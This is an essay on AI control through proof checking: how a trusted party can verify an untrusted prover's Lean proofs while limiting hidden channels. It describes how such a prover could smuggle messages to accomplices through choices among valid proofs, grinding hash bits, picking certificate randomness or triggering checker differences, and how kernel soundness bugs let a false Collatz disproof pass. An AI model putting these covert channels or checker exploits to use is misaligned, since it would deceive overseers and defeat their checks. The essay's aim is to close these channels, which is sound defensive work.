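A lemma makes the climb unnecessary. Call x good if L holds of x and, whenever L holds of some y, it also holds of y + x. The last two assumptions make 1 good. The lemma is that if x is good, so is d(x). This is true because L holds of x and hence of x + x, and adding x twice to any y that satisfies L gives a number that also satisfies L. Applying the lemma 128 times, starting from 1, proves the conclusion. Boolos's full derivation has fewer than 3,280 symbols, while any proof by the lemma-free method he considered has more than 10^38.

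### Normalizing real proofs

The worst cases come from theorems that logicians designed to produce them. Ordinary proofs can be much easier to normalize, as Nikolaou's five proofs about primes were.

| Proof | Nodes before | Nodes after | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid, by contradiction | 74 | 78 | 7 |
| Euclid, with a lemma split off | 94 | 78 | 7 |
| Euclid, in more detail | 119 | 121 | 8 |
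| Goldbach's Fermat numbers | 92 | 86 | 3 |
| Furstenberg's topology | 101 | 94 | 7 |

Three of the five got shorter, and none grew by more than four nodes. But the normalizer did not normalize the library, including all the topology that Furstenberg's proof uses, so the figures show only that removing the lemmas a prover adds to its own file can add little or nothing to a proof's size.

Matthias Baaz and four co-authors went further with Furstenberg's proof in 2008, using a method called cut-elimination by resolution. The method collects what the lemmas contribute into a set of simple logical clauses and searches for a contradiction among them, which serves as the skeleton of a proof without lemmas. One of the proofs they obtained was Euclid's original argument, without the topology. People had to guide parts of the analysis. The method can yield several lemma-free proofs from the same starting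 point, so if a trusted party used it, whoever chose the contradiction would choose what the observer receives.

Running a proof as a program is another way of reducing it, and Rocq users have tried this on large developments. In 2003 Luís Cruz-Filipe and Bas Spitters described extracting a program from a formal proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra, which says that every non-constant polynomial has a root. Their computer ran out of resources on the first attempt, and they had to rework the formalization to get a usable program. Cruz-Filipe and Pierre Letouzey later ran the extracted code and found that it could approximate roots in theory but was too inefficient to do so in practice, which they blamed on how the formalization had been written. Rocq's extraction discards everything in Prop, so fully normalizing the development would presumably have been even harder.

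Mathlib's maintainers avoid unfolding definitions where they can. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) explains that checks of definitional equality are meant to be quick steps inside larger routines, but can trigger an arbitrary amount of unfolding. The structure for fields (number systems with division) has 19 components containing data, and Lean may have to compare all of them to confirm that two fields are the same. Maintainers can mark a definition as irreducible, which stops Lean from unfolding it. A trusted party that wanted to normalize everything would have to make these definitions unfoldable again.

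### A proof whose reduction never ends

Werner conjectured in 2008 that every term in his theory of proof irrelevance has a normal form. *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* (Abel and Coquand, 2020) refuted this with a few lines of code that also work in Lean 3.4.2. Here is the paper's second example in current Lean notation, with some names changed.

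```
def T : Prop := ∀ A : Prop, A → A

theorem same {A B : Prop} (a : A) (b : B) : A = B :=
  propext ⟨fun _ => b, fun _ => a⟩

def delta : T → T := fun z => z (T → T) id z
def omega : T := fun A a => cast (same (id : T → T) a) delta
def Omega : T := delta omega
```

`T` is the proposition that every proposition implies itself. The theorem `same`, which follows from `propext`, states that any two propositions with proofs are equal. `delta` takes a proof `z` of T, uses it on the proposition T → T, and applies the resulting function to `z` itself. `omega` takes any proposition A with a proof `a`. Since T → T and A both have proofs, they are equal, and `cast` uses that equation to turn `delta` into a proof of A.

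`Omega` then reduces as follows:

```
delta omega
omega (T → T) id omega
cast (same id id) delta omega
delta omega
```

In the third line, `cast` converts `delta` from T → T to T → T. The two types are the same, so the reduction rule drops the conversion. This gives the first line again, so the reduction never terminates.

The loop needs three features, all of which Lean has:

- Propositions are impredicative, meaning that a proposition can quantify over all propositions, including itself. This is why `z` can be applied to T → T, which mentions T.
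- The rule for `cast` checks only whether the two types match and never looks at the proof of the equation. In Rocq's ordinary Prop, a conversion whose proof ends in an axiom would get stuck.
- Some proof equates propositions that look different. Here it comes from `propext`. Abel and Coquand's first example instead assumes, absurdly, that all propositions are equal.

The first two features come from the logic's rules, and `propext` is one of Lean's standard axioms, so an auditor who checks only which axioms a proof uses would see nothing unusual. Abel and Coquand point out that the result doesn't make the logic inconsistent. T is true, and `fun A a => a` proves it directly.

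An untrusted prover could exploit this in any theorem. If `h` proves P, so does `Omega P h`, because `Omega` proves that every proposition implies itself. The kernel can accept both proofs, but the second has no normal form. A trusted party could leave the rule for `cast` out of its normalizer, which would then terminate on this term. But the output would still contain the conversion, whose contents the prover could vary.

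Rocq's `SProp` and Agda's `Prop` don't allow programs to convert data along a proof-irrelevant equation, so this example doesn't work there. According to Abel and Coquand, Gaëtan Gilbert proved that this restriction preserves normalization when propositions can't quantify over all propositions. In 2020, Abel and Coquand listed the impredicative case, where propositions can do this, as open.

### Why the kernel can still check such a proof

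To check `Omega`, the kernel has to confirm that `delta` has type T → T and `omega` has type T, but it doesn't need to run either. If it later compares `Omega` with another proof of T, proof irrelevance lets it compare only their types, which avoids the loop that proof irrelevance also helps to cause.

Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page describes an experimental kernel that doesn't even compare the types of proofs when the two expressions containing them are already known to be well-typed. To compare f a h b with f a' h' b', where h and h' are proofs, it only needs to compare a with a' and b with b'. If those match, the proofs must have the same expected type.

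A kernel still has to compute when the statement itself contains data. van den Berg and den Besten give an example based on the Ackermann function A, which grows extremely fast:

A(3, 2^65,536 − 3) = A(4, 3)

The two sides are equal, and "true by definitional equality" is a valid proof. But most checkers would try to evaluate both sides and wouldn't finish before the end of the universe. Van den Berg and den Besten quote earlier researchers who observed that, in practice, a checker can confirm a correct proof but might run forever on an incorrect one.

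One proposal is a type theory without definitional equality, in which the proof has to cite every computation step explicitly. Checking then takes at most quadratic time in the size of the input. This can make a prover harder to control, because proofs now contain the steps a kernel would otherwise have computed, and the prover would often have some choice in how to arrange them.

Such extreme cases rarely reach the kernel in ordinary libraries. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one new checker can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, without normalizing the proofs.

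### Why Lean's ideal equality is undecidable

Skipping proofs doesn't solve every problem, because programs can compute by recursion on a proof. Lean accepts a recursive function if the user proves that it terminates. The proof shows that the starting value is accessible, which roughly means that every chain of decreasing values from it ends. This proof contains accessibility proofs for the smaller values, and each recursive call uses one of them.

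The basic rule unfolds a call only if the accessibility proof begins with its constructor, `intro`. But one can extract the smaller proofs from any accessibility proof h and recombine them with `intro`. The result proves the same proposition as h, so proof irrelevance makes the two definitionally equal. In the ideal theory, every call can therefore unfold, even when h is only an assumption.

Carneiro (2025) uses this to show that no algorithm can decide Lean's ideal equality. Take an assumption h₀ which says that 0 is accessible when "smaller" is replaced by "greater". This amounts to saying that counting upwards from 0 must eventually stop. It is false, but a proof can contain false assumptions, for instance in an argument by contradiction. Now choose a computer program M and define

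f(n, h) = f(n + 1, h′) if M runs for at least n steps, and 0 otherwise

where h′ is the smaller accessibility proof extracted from h. If M halts, f(0, h₀) unfolds to 0 after finitely many calls. If M runs forever, the unfolding never gets to 0. An algorithm that could always tell whether f(0, h₀) and 0 are definitionally equal would also tell whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

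Lean's implemented check therefore recognizes only some of the equalities in the ideal theory. One consequence is that it hasn't been transitive: it could accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. James Hanson posted an example adapted from Carneiro's thesis in a forum thread started by Olšák (2026), *Equality without axioms*. The function `f` counts down to 0 and then returns `true`, and `p` is a proof that 1 is accessible, which Lean isn't allowed to unfold. With the names slightly simplified, Lean responded like this:

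```
f 1 p = f 1 (Acc.intro 1 (inv 1 p))                    -- accepted
f 1 (Acc.intro 1 (inv 1 p)) = f 0 (inv 1 p 0 lt)       -- accepted
f 1 p = f 0 (inv 1 p 0 lt)                            -- rejected
```

The first equation holds by proof irrelevance, since its two sides differ only in their proofs. The second holds by unfolding, since the accessibility proof now starts with `intro`. The third would require the checker to replace `p` with the version that starts with `intro`, which it doesn't do. Users can still prove the third equation without axioms by explicitly chaining the first two. Hanson also found a failure unrelated to accessibility that comes from Lean's rules for merging equivalent objects, so restricting recursion alone would not have restored transitivity.

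*Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026) notes that reducing a term doesn't always preserve its type, because Lean's implemented check for definitional equality is not transitive. So when a trusted party normalizes a proof that the kernel has accepted, the kernel could reject the result, and whether it does may depend on which proof the prover chose.

Felicissimo and colleagues explain that Lean prevents endless loops by putting an adjustable limit on the number of computation steps, but small changes to the rules for what Lean unfolds can break previously accepted proofs. Versions since 4.19, released in May 2025, also do not unfold termination proofs by default. According to Lean's release notes, this reliably stops the kernel from reducing functions defined with such proofs.

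Felicissimo and colleagues present two designs. One makes equality decidable by removing automatic unfolding, so users have to cite an equation each time they unfold a recursive call. When the researchers did arithmetic on Church numerals with a verified evaluator, citing the equation was orders of magnitude slower than unfolding automatically. The other design allows automatic unfolding, and the researchers prove that any statement provable in it also has a proof in the decidable design. Rocq doesn't need to construct that second proof because no later computation depends on it, so it can just record that the statement holds.

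### The kernel revision of 2026

Lean's developers have recently been changing its rules. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, wrote in October 2026 that Arthur Adjedj had submitted several parts of a "kernel renovation plan". Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says the plan is meant to make it easier to write a checker.

On 3 December 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on the social network Mathstodon that Lean's latest nightly build, an automatic test version, had "A decidable, transitive definitional equality algorithm", adding "I think!". The claim still needs confirmation from Lean's release notes or the renovation plan. The release candidate 4.37.0-rc1 dates from 18 November, about two weeks earlier.

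If the post is right, the new algorithm can't decide the same ideal equality as before, since Carneiro showed that no algorithm can. The developers must have removed or restricted some of the old rules, and the automatic unfolding of recursive calls is an obvious candidate. Users would then have a clearer rule for what the kernel accepts, and the result would depend less on the order in which the kernel tries things. Transitivity would also remove the known reason that rewriting a proof can make the kernel reject it.

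Normalizing proofs could still take far too long, since Statman's lower bound applies even to equality in the typed lambda calculus, which is decidable and transitive. `Omega` could also keep looping if Lean retains `propext`, impredicative propositions and the rule for `cast`. Abel and Coquand left open whether a theory with these features can have decidable equality, because a checker can compare proofs without normalizing them.

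## Checking a proof and then throwing it away

Normalization can take longer than anyone could wait, and it usually leaves the prover some choice. A trusted party can avoid both problems by not passing on a proof at all:

1. People write the statement, with every definition it depends on, before the prover submits anything.
2. The prover submits a file that is supposed to contain a proof.
3. A checker on an isolated machine reads the file and determines whether it proves the statement from permitted axioms.
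4. The machine destroys the file and everything made from it, including logs, caches and compiled copies.
5. The machine releases one of two fixed outputs, "valid" or "no result".

Every valid proof produces the output "valid", so f is constant and no residual bits remain, as in the swap example. This holds however many normal proofs the statement has. A prover could encode a whole book in a normal proof of the two-symbol statement, and the observer would still receive only "valid".

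An untrusted prover can also submit an invalid proof, or nothing. Because the checker has only two possible outputs, the prover controls at most one bit per statement, and only if it has a valid proof to withhold. It can still influence people by refusing on purpose or choosing when to answer. If the statement has no proof and the checker is sound, every submission produces "no result", so the prover has no control over the output.

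All failures have to produce the same output. Lean's error messages quote the code that failed, so if the machine released them, a prover could submit a broken proof and put a message of its own in the name of the failing lemma.

Much of this procedure already exists in software. Lean's *Comparator*, which its developers built to support competitions for AI provers, takes a trusted file called `Challenge`. This contains the statement, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. The prover supplies a file called `Solution`. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox that restricts where it can write, because compiling a Lean file also runs any code its author put there. It then exports the results as plain data, and makes three checks:

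- everything the statement depends on is the same in both files;
- the proof uses only permitted axioms;
- the kernel accepts the exported proof.

Compiling the prover's file before running Comparator is unsafe, because the file's code could alter the challenge so that Comparator looks for a different proof. Comparator also doesn't delete the solution, so a trusted party would have to delete it and suppress all of Comparator's output except the verdict.

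### The provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a machine like this at the end of a dialogue and called it a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, after the usual axioms of set theory. In the dialogue, Alice wants a safe AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Sealing it in a chamber on the Moon doesn't help, because it can manipulate the people who read its answers. Limiting the answers to a few bits doesn't help if the question is which of two policies is better, because nobody can check the answer. Alice ends up with an AI that may only submit proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys the proof.

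Bob admits that this might work but objects that it is now useless. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, Bob asks how the answer would save the world. Researchers in Bob's field almost never know exactly which theorem they need, and most of their work is thinking up theorems. Letting the AI suggest theorems would give it a rich output channel again.

Bob's objection is hard to answer for open-ended research, but it applies less widely than it seems to, because people often already have the thing they want to know about. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers whose correctness depends on a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who runs the test needs to know that the hypothesis is true but doesn't need the proof. Similarly, a company that has written a program and a specification can benefit from a single bit confirming that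 the program meets the specification.

A later proposal on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, starts from the same setup, in which a theorem checker outputs one bit and discards the proof. It then replaces the written proof with an interactive one, in which the verifier asks the prover a series of questions and uses random numbers that the prover can't see. By a theorem in complexity theory, IP = PSPACE, such a verifier needs only polynomial time to settle any yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory. The output is still one bit. A commenter raised a version of Bob's objection, that learning that a design exists doesn't give anyone the design. The proposed solution is to extract the design through many yes-or-no questions.

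### Theorem provers that keep no proofs

Some proof assistants have thrown proofs away since the 1970s, though to save memory. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recounts that Robin Milner's first system, Stanford LCF, kept running out of memory because it stored whole proofs. It ran on a machine with little more than a megabyte, shared by dozens of researchers. Milner decided that its successor, Edinburgh LCF, would carry out each step of a proof but store only the theorems.

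To make this safe, Milner designed a programming language, ML, in which a programmer can define a type and restrict which functions may create its values. Theorems have the type `thm`, and only the kernel's inference rules can create one. Two of the rules in a modern descendant, HOL Light, have these types:

```
REFL : term -> thm
MP   : thm -> thm -> thm
```

`REFL` takes an expression t and returns the theorem t = t. `MP` takes the theorems "if A then B" and A, and returns the theorem B. The result doesn't contain the two theorems it came from. So two derivations that prove the same statement without assumptions produce the same value, and no program that receives this value can determine which derivation produced it. Paulson quotes the 1979 preface to Edinburgh LCF, which says that this security "releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs". In *Memories*, Paulson (2022) credits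 Talia Ringer with the name "ephemeral proof objects" for the proofs that such a kernel could build but never does.

Discarding the checked proof doesn't hide the prover's choices from a human observer, because users of these systems still write proof scripts and normally keep them. A script contains the names, lemmas and ordering that its author chose. Paulson wants people to keep scripts and make them legible, partly because sceptical readers may not trust any computer check. Reading a script can also reveal a wrong definition, since the steps won't go the way the reader expects. A trusted party worried about an untrusted prover would have to delete the script too, and would lose this safeguard.

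Rocq has a weaker alternative to discarding proofs. Most Rocq proofs end with the command `Qed`, which makes the theorem opaque, so later work can cite it but can't unfold its proof. Like proof irrelevance, opacity limits what later computations can depend on. But Rocq still saves the proof in the compiled file, and anyone can print it.

### The check of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, Alice's example, has since gone through most of this procedure. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof found with the company's AI, Claude, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. There was no paper because written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

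One day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), a joint statement, certified the proof as correct. The formal statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, where experts had already vetted it. Under that statement, if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then s has real part 1/2, unless s is −2, −4, −6 and so on, or 1, where the function has no finite value. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has exactly the same statement. The proof checkers then ran on an exported copy that contained only data, so that no code in the original files could interfere.

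Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the details for the five theorems in the release, which also cover the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The exported proof takes up 61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB after compression. These were some of the results on the first day:

| Checker | Result | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda, an independent kernel in Rust | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
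| con-leche, a kernel with a correctness proof | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean | Accepted | 5 of the 175,187 modules needed a higher step limit |
| Older con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | They didn't support one type definition in the proof |

By making one binary choice in each file, a prover could hide about 22,000 characters of text, or some 3,600 words, in a proof of this size. Somebody who learned only that the proof was valid would receive none of that text. Nobody destroyed this proof, and Sutherland offers the export for download. But people were willing to accept the theorem before they understood the proof, so destroying it would have done little to reduce their certainty on that first day.

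Volunteers tried to shorten the original proof by deleting unused code, but according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this would have removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On November 25 Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a second proof, a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines. Jay writes that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the rewrite takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer that already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

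In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) checked the rewrite and found its five statements identical to the originals. After five hours, all six kernels had accepted the rewrite and Comparator printed "Your solution is okay!" Someone who sees only this verdict can't tell whether the prover submitted 17 million lines or 76,000.

An observer who receives the full table of results might be able to tell the two proofs apart. Two of the checkers shipped with Lean 4.36.0 declined the original, whereas all six kernels in Rubinstein's run accepted the rewrite. Newer versions of the checkers could explain this, but a prover could produce a similar difference on purpose by using a feature it knows some checkers don't support. A table of results from six checkers can therefore carry up to six bits. A prover may also be able to push a checker past its step limit,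 as a few computations in the original did with lean4lean.

The trusted party should therefore decide in advance how to combine the results, and publish only the combination. The test setup described on Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* page does something similar, probably for convenience, by reporting every kind of failure as "rejected".

Publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, can let a prover send a message even after the proof is discarded. Sutherland gives the SHA-256 hash of the exported proof so that others can confirm they have the same file, which is good practice in an open check. But a prover can keep changing a name in its proof until the first 20 bits of the hash match its message. This takes about a million attempts on average, which is easy for a small file. An accomplice can then read the message from the hash alone.

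### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

All of this relies on the checker. If it accepts an invalid proof, the observer receives "valid" for a statement that may be false. This happened in July 2026 with the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

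On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI help, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. Both Lean's kernel and the copy of nanoda that Kumar used accepted it. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains how this happened.

The error was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by a list of ways to build its elements, and it is nested if it occurs inside another type in its own definition, like a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. The kernel processes such a definition by replacing the nested part with an auxiliary type. If a parameter of the nested part wasn't mentioned in any of the data, it disappeared during this replacement, so the kernel never checked it. An attacker could put a nonsensical term there and prove "False", from which anything follows.

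nanoda did check that parameter, but it had an unrelated bug that let the particular term through. Its developers had fixed this a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, and Kumar's version was out of date. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of "False", and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

Lean's normal front end would have caught the bad term, so an attacker had to send the definition straight to the kernel with a metaprogram. De Moura rejected the suggestion to restrict metaprograms, because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly. The flaw was in the kernel, so an attacker could exploit it even with Comparator's sandbox, as the release notes from Lean (2026) confirm.

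De Moura said at the time, "This is going to keep happening," a comment quoted in a security advisory (Openwall, 2026). AI has made such bugs easier to find. A week earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug didn't affect Comparator. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's editor displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof. This time the kernel was sound, and the flaw was in a low-level function that extracts parts of strings.

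There is less evidence that AI provers exploit such bugs unprompted. Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to. But an untrusted prover might still try, so the checker has to withstand such attempts.

How much a prover can say in a hidden message depends on the kind of bug. A bug that makes the kernel accept a bad proof lets the prover choose "valid" where it should have had no choice. That conveys at most one bit, though it may be dangerous if people act on the false theorem. A bug that lets the file's own code escape from the sandbox is much worse for secrecy, because the code could then write anything to the machine's output, and f would no longer be the function the trusted party intended.

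### Whether to keep the proofs

The false disproof revived an old dispute about whether to store proofs. Two days after the bug became public, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that stored proofs had turned out to be a useless burden. Paulson compares them to a spare car that is towed everywhere in case of a breakdown and then doesn't start either. Defenders of stored proofs say that an independent program can recheck them, but Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The independent checker nanoda had missed this error too.

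Paulson's other argument is about kernel size. Systems with proof objects, such as Lean and Rocq, build features like nested inductive types into their kernels, where a mistake can make the logic unsound. Isabelle and the HOL systems construct the same features from a few simple axioms. This is laborious, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem.

De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, weakens the first argument. While Lean's developers were dealing with the bug, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI specialized in security to search the kernel for more bugs. It found several other programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. They were found by a deliberate search, not in proofs that people had relied on, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first misses. The Collatz file got through because it exploited two bugs at once, one of which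 was already fixed. Paulson's point about the kernel's size seems sounder, and de Moura's account doesn't refute it.

Paulson also concedes in his earlier essay that the main drawback of keeping no proofs is that a sceptic has to trust the kernel, because there is nothing to check independently. The same drawback applies to a trusted party that destroys proofs. Suppose it had checked the Collatz file on July 26 with the same two programs, which would both have accepted it, and then deleted the file. On July 28 the party would have learned that its kernel was faulty, but it would have had no file to recheck with the repaired one. It could only withdraw the verdict and ask the prover for another proof, which the prover might refuse to give.

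Two precautions reduce this risk. The trusted party can run every checker it intends to use before deleting the file, and record the checkers' version numbers, which don't depend on the prover's choice. Or it can keep the file in a sealed archive that only checking programs read. f then remains constant for everyone outside as long as the seal holds, but an accomplice might steal the file, which couldn't happen if it had been destroyed.

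### Kernels with correctness proofs

Lean's developers responded to the bugs by building more checkers and proving some of them correct. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, includes kernels written in languages as different as Haskell and x86 assembly. Breitner put the total at 36 in December 2026.

Breitner's first attempt at a trustworthy checker borrowed from LCF. It was a modified nanoda that justified each step in a small built-in system for set theory. If it simplified one expression to another, for example, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. Each proof it accepted would have been safe, although this gave no guarantee about the checker in general. Breitner worked on it with Claude for several weeks before giving it up because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

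The successor, con-leche, relies on a proof written in advance. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote the checker and a proof that any collection of definitions and theorems the checker accepts has a model in set theory. "False" has no model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. In October 2026 de Moura announced that Lean would ship with four additional kernels, including con-leche, and that the command `lake check --paranoid` runs all of them. The correctness proof apparently hasn't made con-leche slow, since it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib.

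Users of con-leche still have to trust several things. Its correctness proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain errors. To guard against these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share a bug, so a proof that passes both programs is safer than one that passes either alone.

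Verification also finds bugs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that work on a correctness proof for the lean4lean kernel exposed a soundness bug. But lean4lean still shared the official kernel's flaw when the false disproof appeared, because its treatment of inductive types was copied from that kernel and nobody had yet verified that part.

These correctness proofs cover which proofs a checker accepts. They don't show that it keeps a proof's contents out of its logs or takes the same time on every proof, so the trusted party still has to handle both problems by isolating the machine and controlling its output.

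### Convincing people who can't see the proof

Once the proof is discarded, outsiders have only the trusted party's word that it existed. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can instead give them very strong evidence that somebody has a proof of the theorem, without revealing anything about the proof itself. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) helped introduce the method to mathematicians.

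Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built the first such system for Lean, called zkPi. It turns a user's Lean proof of a public statement into a short certificate that anyone can check without further contact with the user. One application is certifying that a secret program is correct when the proof would reveal part of its source code. zkPi produced certificates for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib, taking at most 4.5 minutes per theorem. It handles only part of Lean's logic. Wang, Li and colleagues note in *microLean and macroLean* (2026) that zkPi lacks quotient types, which Lean uses to merge equivalent objects.

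Their own system, macroLean, covers all of Lean by running a slightly modified nanoda inside a virtual machine that keeps cryptographic evidence of its own execution:

1. An ordinary program exports the Lean proof as data and computes the data's SHA-256 hash.
2. nanoda checks the data inside the virtual machine, which produces a large certificate that the program ran correctly.
3. A second cryptographic system replaces this with a small certificate that somebody ran the check successfully, and hides the data.

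The final certificates are about 4 KB, but each took 15 to 19 minutes to produce, even for facts as simple as n + 0 = 0 + n. Verifying one takes over a hundred times as long as checking the original proof in Lean, so at this scale the only reason to use one is to keep the proof secret.

Zero-knowledge systems need random numbers, so one proof can have a huge number of valid certificates. Write C(v, r) for the certificate made from the proof v and the random numbers r. The standard guarantee is that if r is truly random, no feasible test can distinguish C(v, r) from C(v′, r) for any two valid proofs v and v′ of the same statement. This protects a person who wants to keep a proof secret, but an untrusted prover may want to reveal its proof. A prover that makes its own certificate also chooses r, and nothing forces it to choose at random.

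The prover could choose among certificates instead of proofs by generating certificates until the first ten bits of one match its message. This takes about 1,000 attempts, or roughly eleven days of computing at macroLean's speed, though faster hardware or a better method would shorten that.

The trusted party can close this channel by making the certificate itself, with its own random numbers. It checks the proof, generates C(v, r), and destroys both v and r. Observers may receive any of a vast number of certificates, but which one they get no longer depends detectably on the prover.

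macroLean would need a further change, because it publishes two other values that vary with the proof: the hash of the data and the number of declarations in it. Wang and colleagues argue that an adversary can't learn anything about the original proof from the outputs. An accomplice who has agreed on two candidate files with the prover can nevertheless hash both of them and see which one matches. The trusted party would have to hide these values inside the certificate as well.

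Hiding the proof also makes bugs in the checker harder to spot. According to Wang and colleagues, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common form of encryption without publishing it. The security company Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's code and used them to produce a valid certificate for an even better algorithm, which it didn't have. The false disproof in the Collatz file, by contrast, was there for other people to read, so they could work out what was wrong with it.

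If nobody trusts a single party to choose the random numbers, the observers can supply them. *Fair-Zero Knowledge* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) considers a dishonest prover that colludes with some of the people checking its proof. Each checker first sends the prover a private message in a sealed envelope, and all later communication is public. An honest checker who accepts the proof can be sure that nobody else learned anything beyond the truth of the statement. Lepinski and colleagues say their main technical difficulty was removing every possibility of steganography, and one of the tools they developed for this is called Unique Zero Knowledge.

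The steganography-free protocols of Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a similar idea. The honest set-up phase fixes all random numbers in advance, since most cryptography needs them and they can't be banned. Neither system was designed for Lean, and a certificate for a proof as large as the first Riemann proof would presumably take far too long to produce with current tools.

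## Removing choice when the answer itself contains data

A one-bit verdict is enough for a user who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. But if the user needs a factor of a number, a circuit design or a working program, the prover has to send the object itself, and may be able to choose which one.

In Lean, the two requests have different types.

```
theorem has_factor : ∃ d : Nat, 1 < d ∧ d < 91 ∧ 91 % d = 0 :=
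  ⟨7, by decide⟩

def factor : {d : Nat // 1 < d ∧ d < 91 ∧ 91 % d = 0} :=
  ⟨7, by decide⟩
```

Both `has_factor` and `factor` contain the number 7 and evidence that it divides 91. `has_factor` proves a proposition, so a trusted party can check it and delete it, and Lean treats it as equal to a proof that uses 13. `factor` is a pair whose first half is data. Lean still treats any two proofs that 7 divides 91 as equal, but any program can read the 7 and tell it apart from 13. Normalization leaves both numbers unchanged, and the pair can't be deleted without losing the answer.

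The trusted party can therefore delete only the evidence. If W is the set of valid witnesses, the prover's choice among them can still carry up to log₂ |W| bits. When the witness is a nontrivial factor of 91, that is one bit, because 7 and 13 both qualify.

### Problems with one answer and problems with many

Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorization, apart from the order of the factors. For example, 360 is 2 · 2 · 2 · 3 · 3 · 5. These six factors can be written in 60 orders, so a prover that chooses the order can send 5.9 bits. If the trusted party sorts the factors before publishing them, the prover can't send any.

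There are usually many ways to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. One example is the map of the six Australian states and the Northern Territory. South Australia, which borders all the other mainland regions, can have any of the three colours. That leaves two for Western Australia. The Northern Territory, Queensland, New South Wales and Victoria then each have only one possible colour, so the mainland has six colourings. Tasmania is an island and can have any of the three colours, which brings the total to 18.

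The trusted party can remove some of this choice by renaming the colours so that Western Australia is always red, the Northern Territory green and South Australia blue. Three colourings remain, which differ only in Tasmania's colour.

| What the trusted party publishes | Possible outputs | Residual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prime factors of 360, in the prover's order | 60 | 5.9 |
| Prime factors of 360, sorted | 1 | 0 |
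| A three-colouring of Australia | 18 | 4.2 |
| The same, with the colours renamed | 3 | 1.6 |

Every further island would add another 1.6 bits, so an archipelago could carry a long message.

*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) gives satisfiability (SAT) as another problem with many answers. The task is to find values for true-or-false variables that make a given formula true. A formula with n variables can have up to 2^n solutions, in which case the prover could encode n bits in its choice of solution.

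### Asking for the first valid answer

Renaming colours works because the trusted party knows how to turn one solution into another. In most problems, it has no rule for converting the prover's answer into a standard one. It can instead ask a question with only one right answer, such as which valid answer comes first in a fixed order.

For the map, suppose the trusted party lists the regions as Western Australia, the Northern Territory, South Australia, Queensland, New South Wales, Victoria and Tasmania, and orders the colours red, green, blue. The first valid colouring in lexicographic (dictionary) order is then red, green, blue, red, green, red, red.

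In Lean, the trusted party can put the requirement into the type.

```
def Least (P : Nat → Prop) := {x : Nat // P x ∧ ∀ y, P y → x ≤ y}
```

To supply an element of this type, the prover needs a number x with the property P and a proof that no smaller number has it. If x and x′ both qualify, then x ≤ x′ and x′ ≤ x, so they are the same number. The trusted party checks the pair, deletes the proof and prints x in ordinary digits. It uses ordinary digits because equal numbers can be written differently, as with `3 + 4` and `7`. For 91, it can only print 7.

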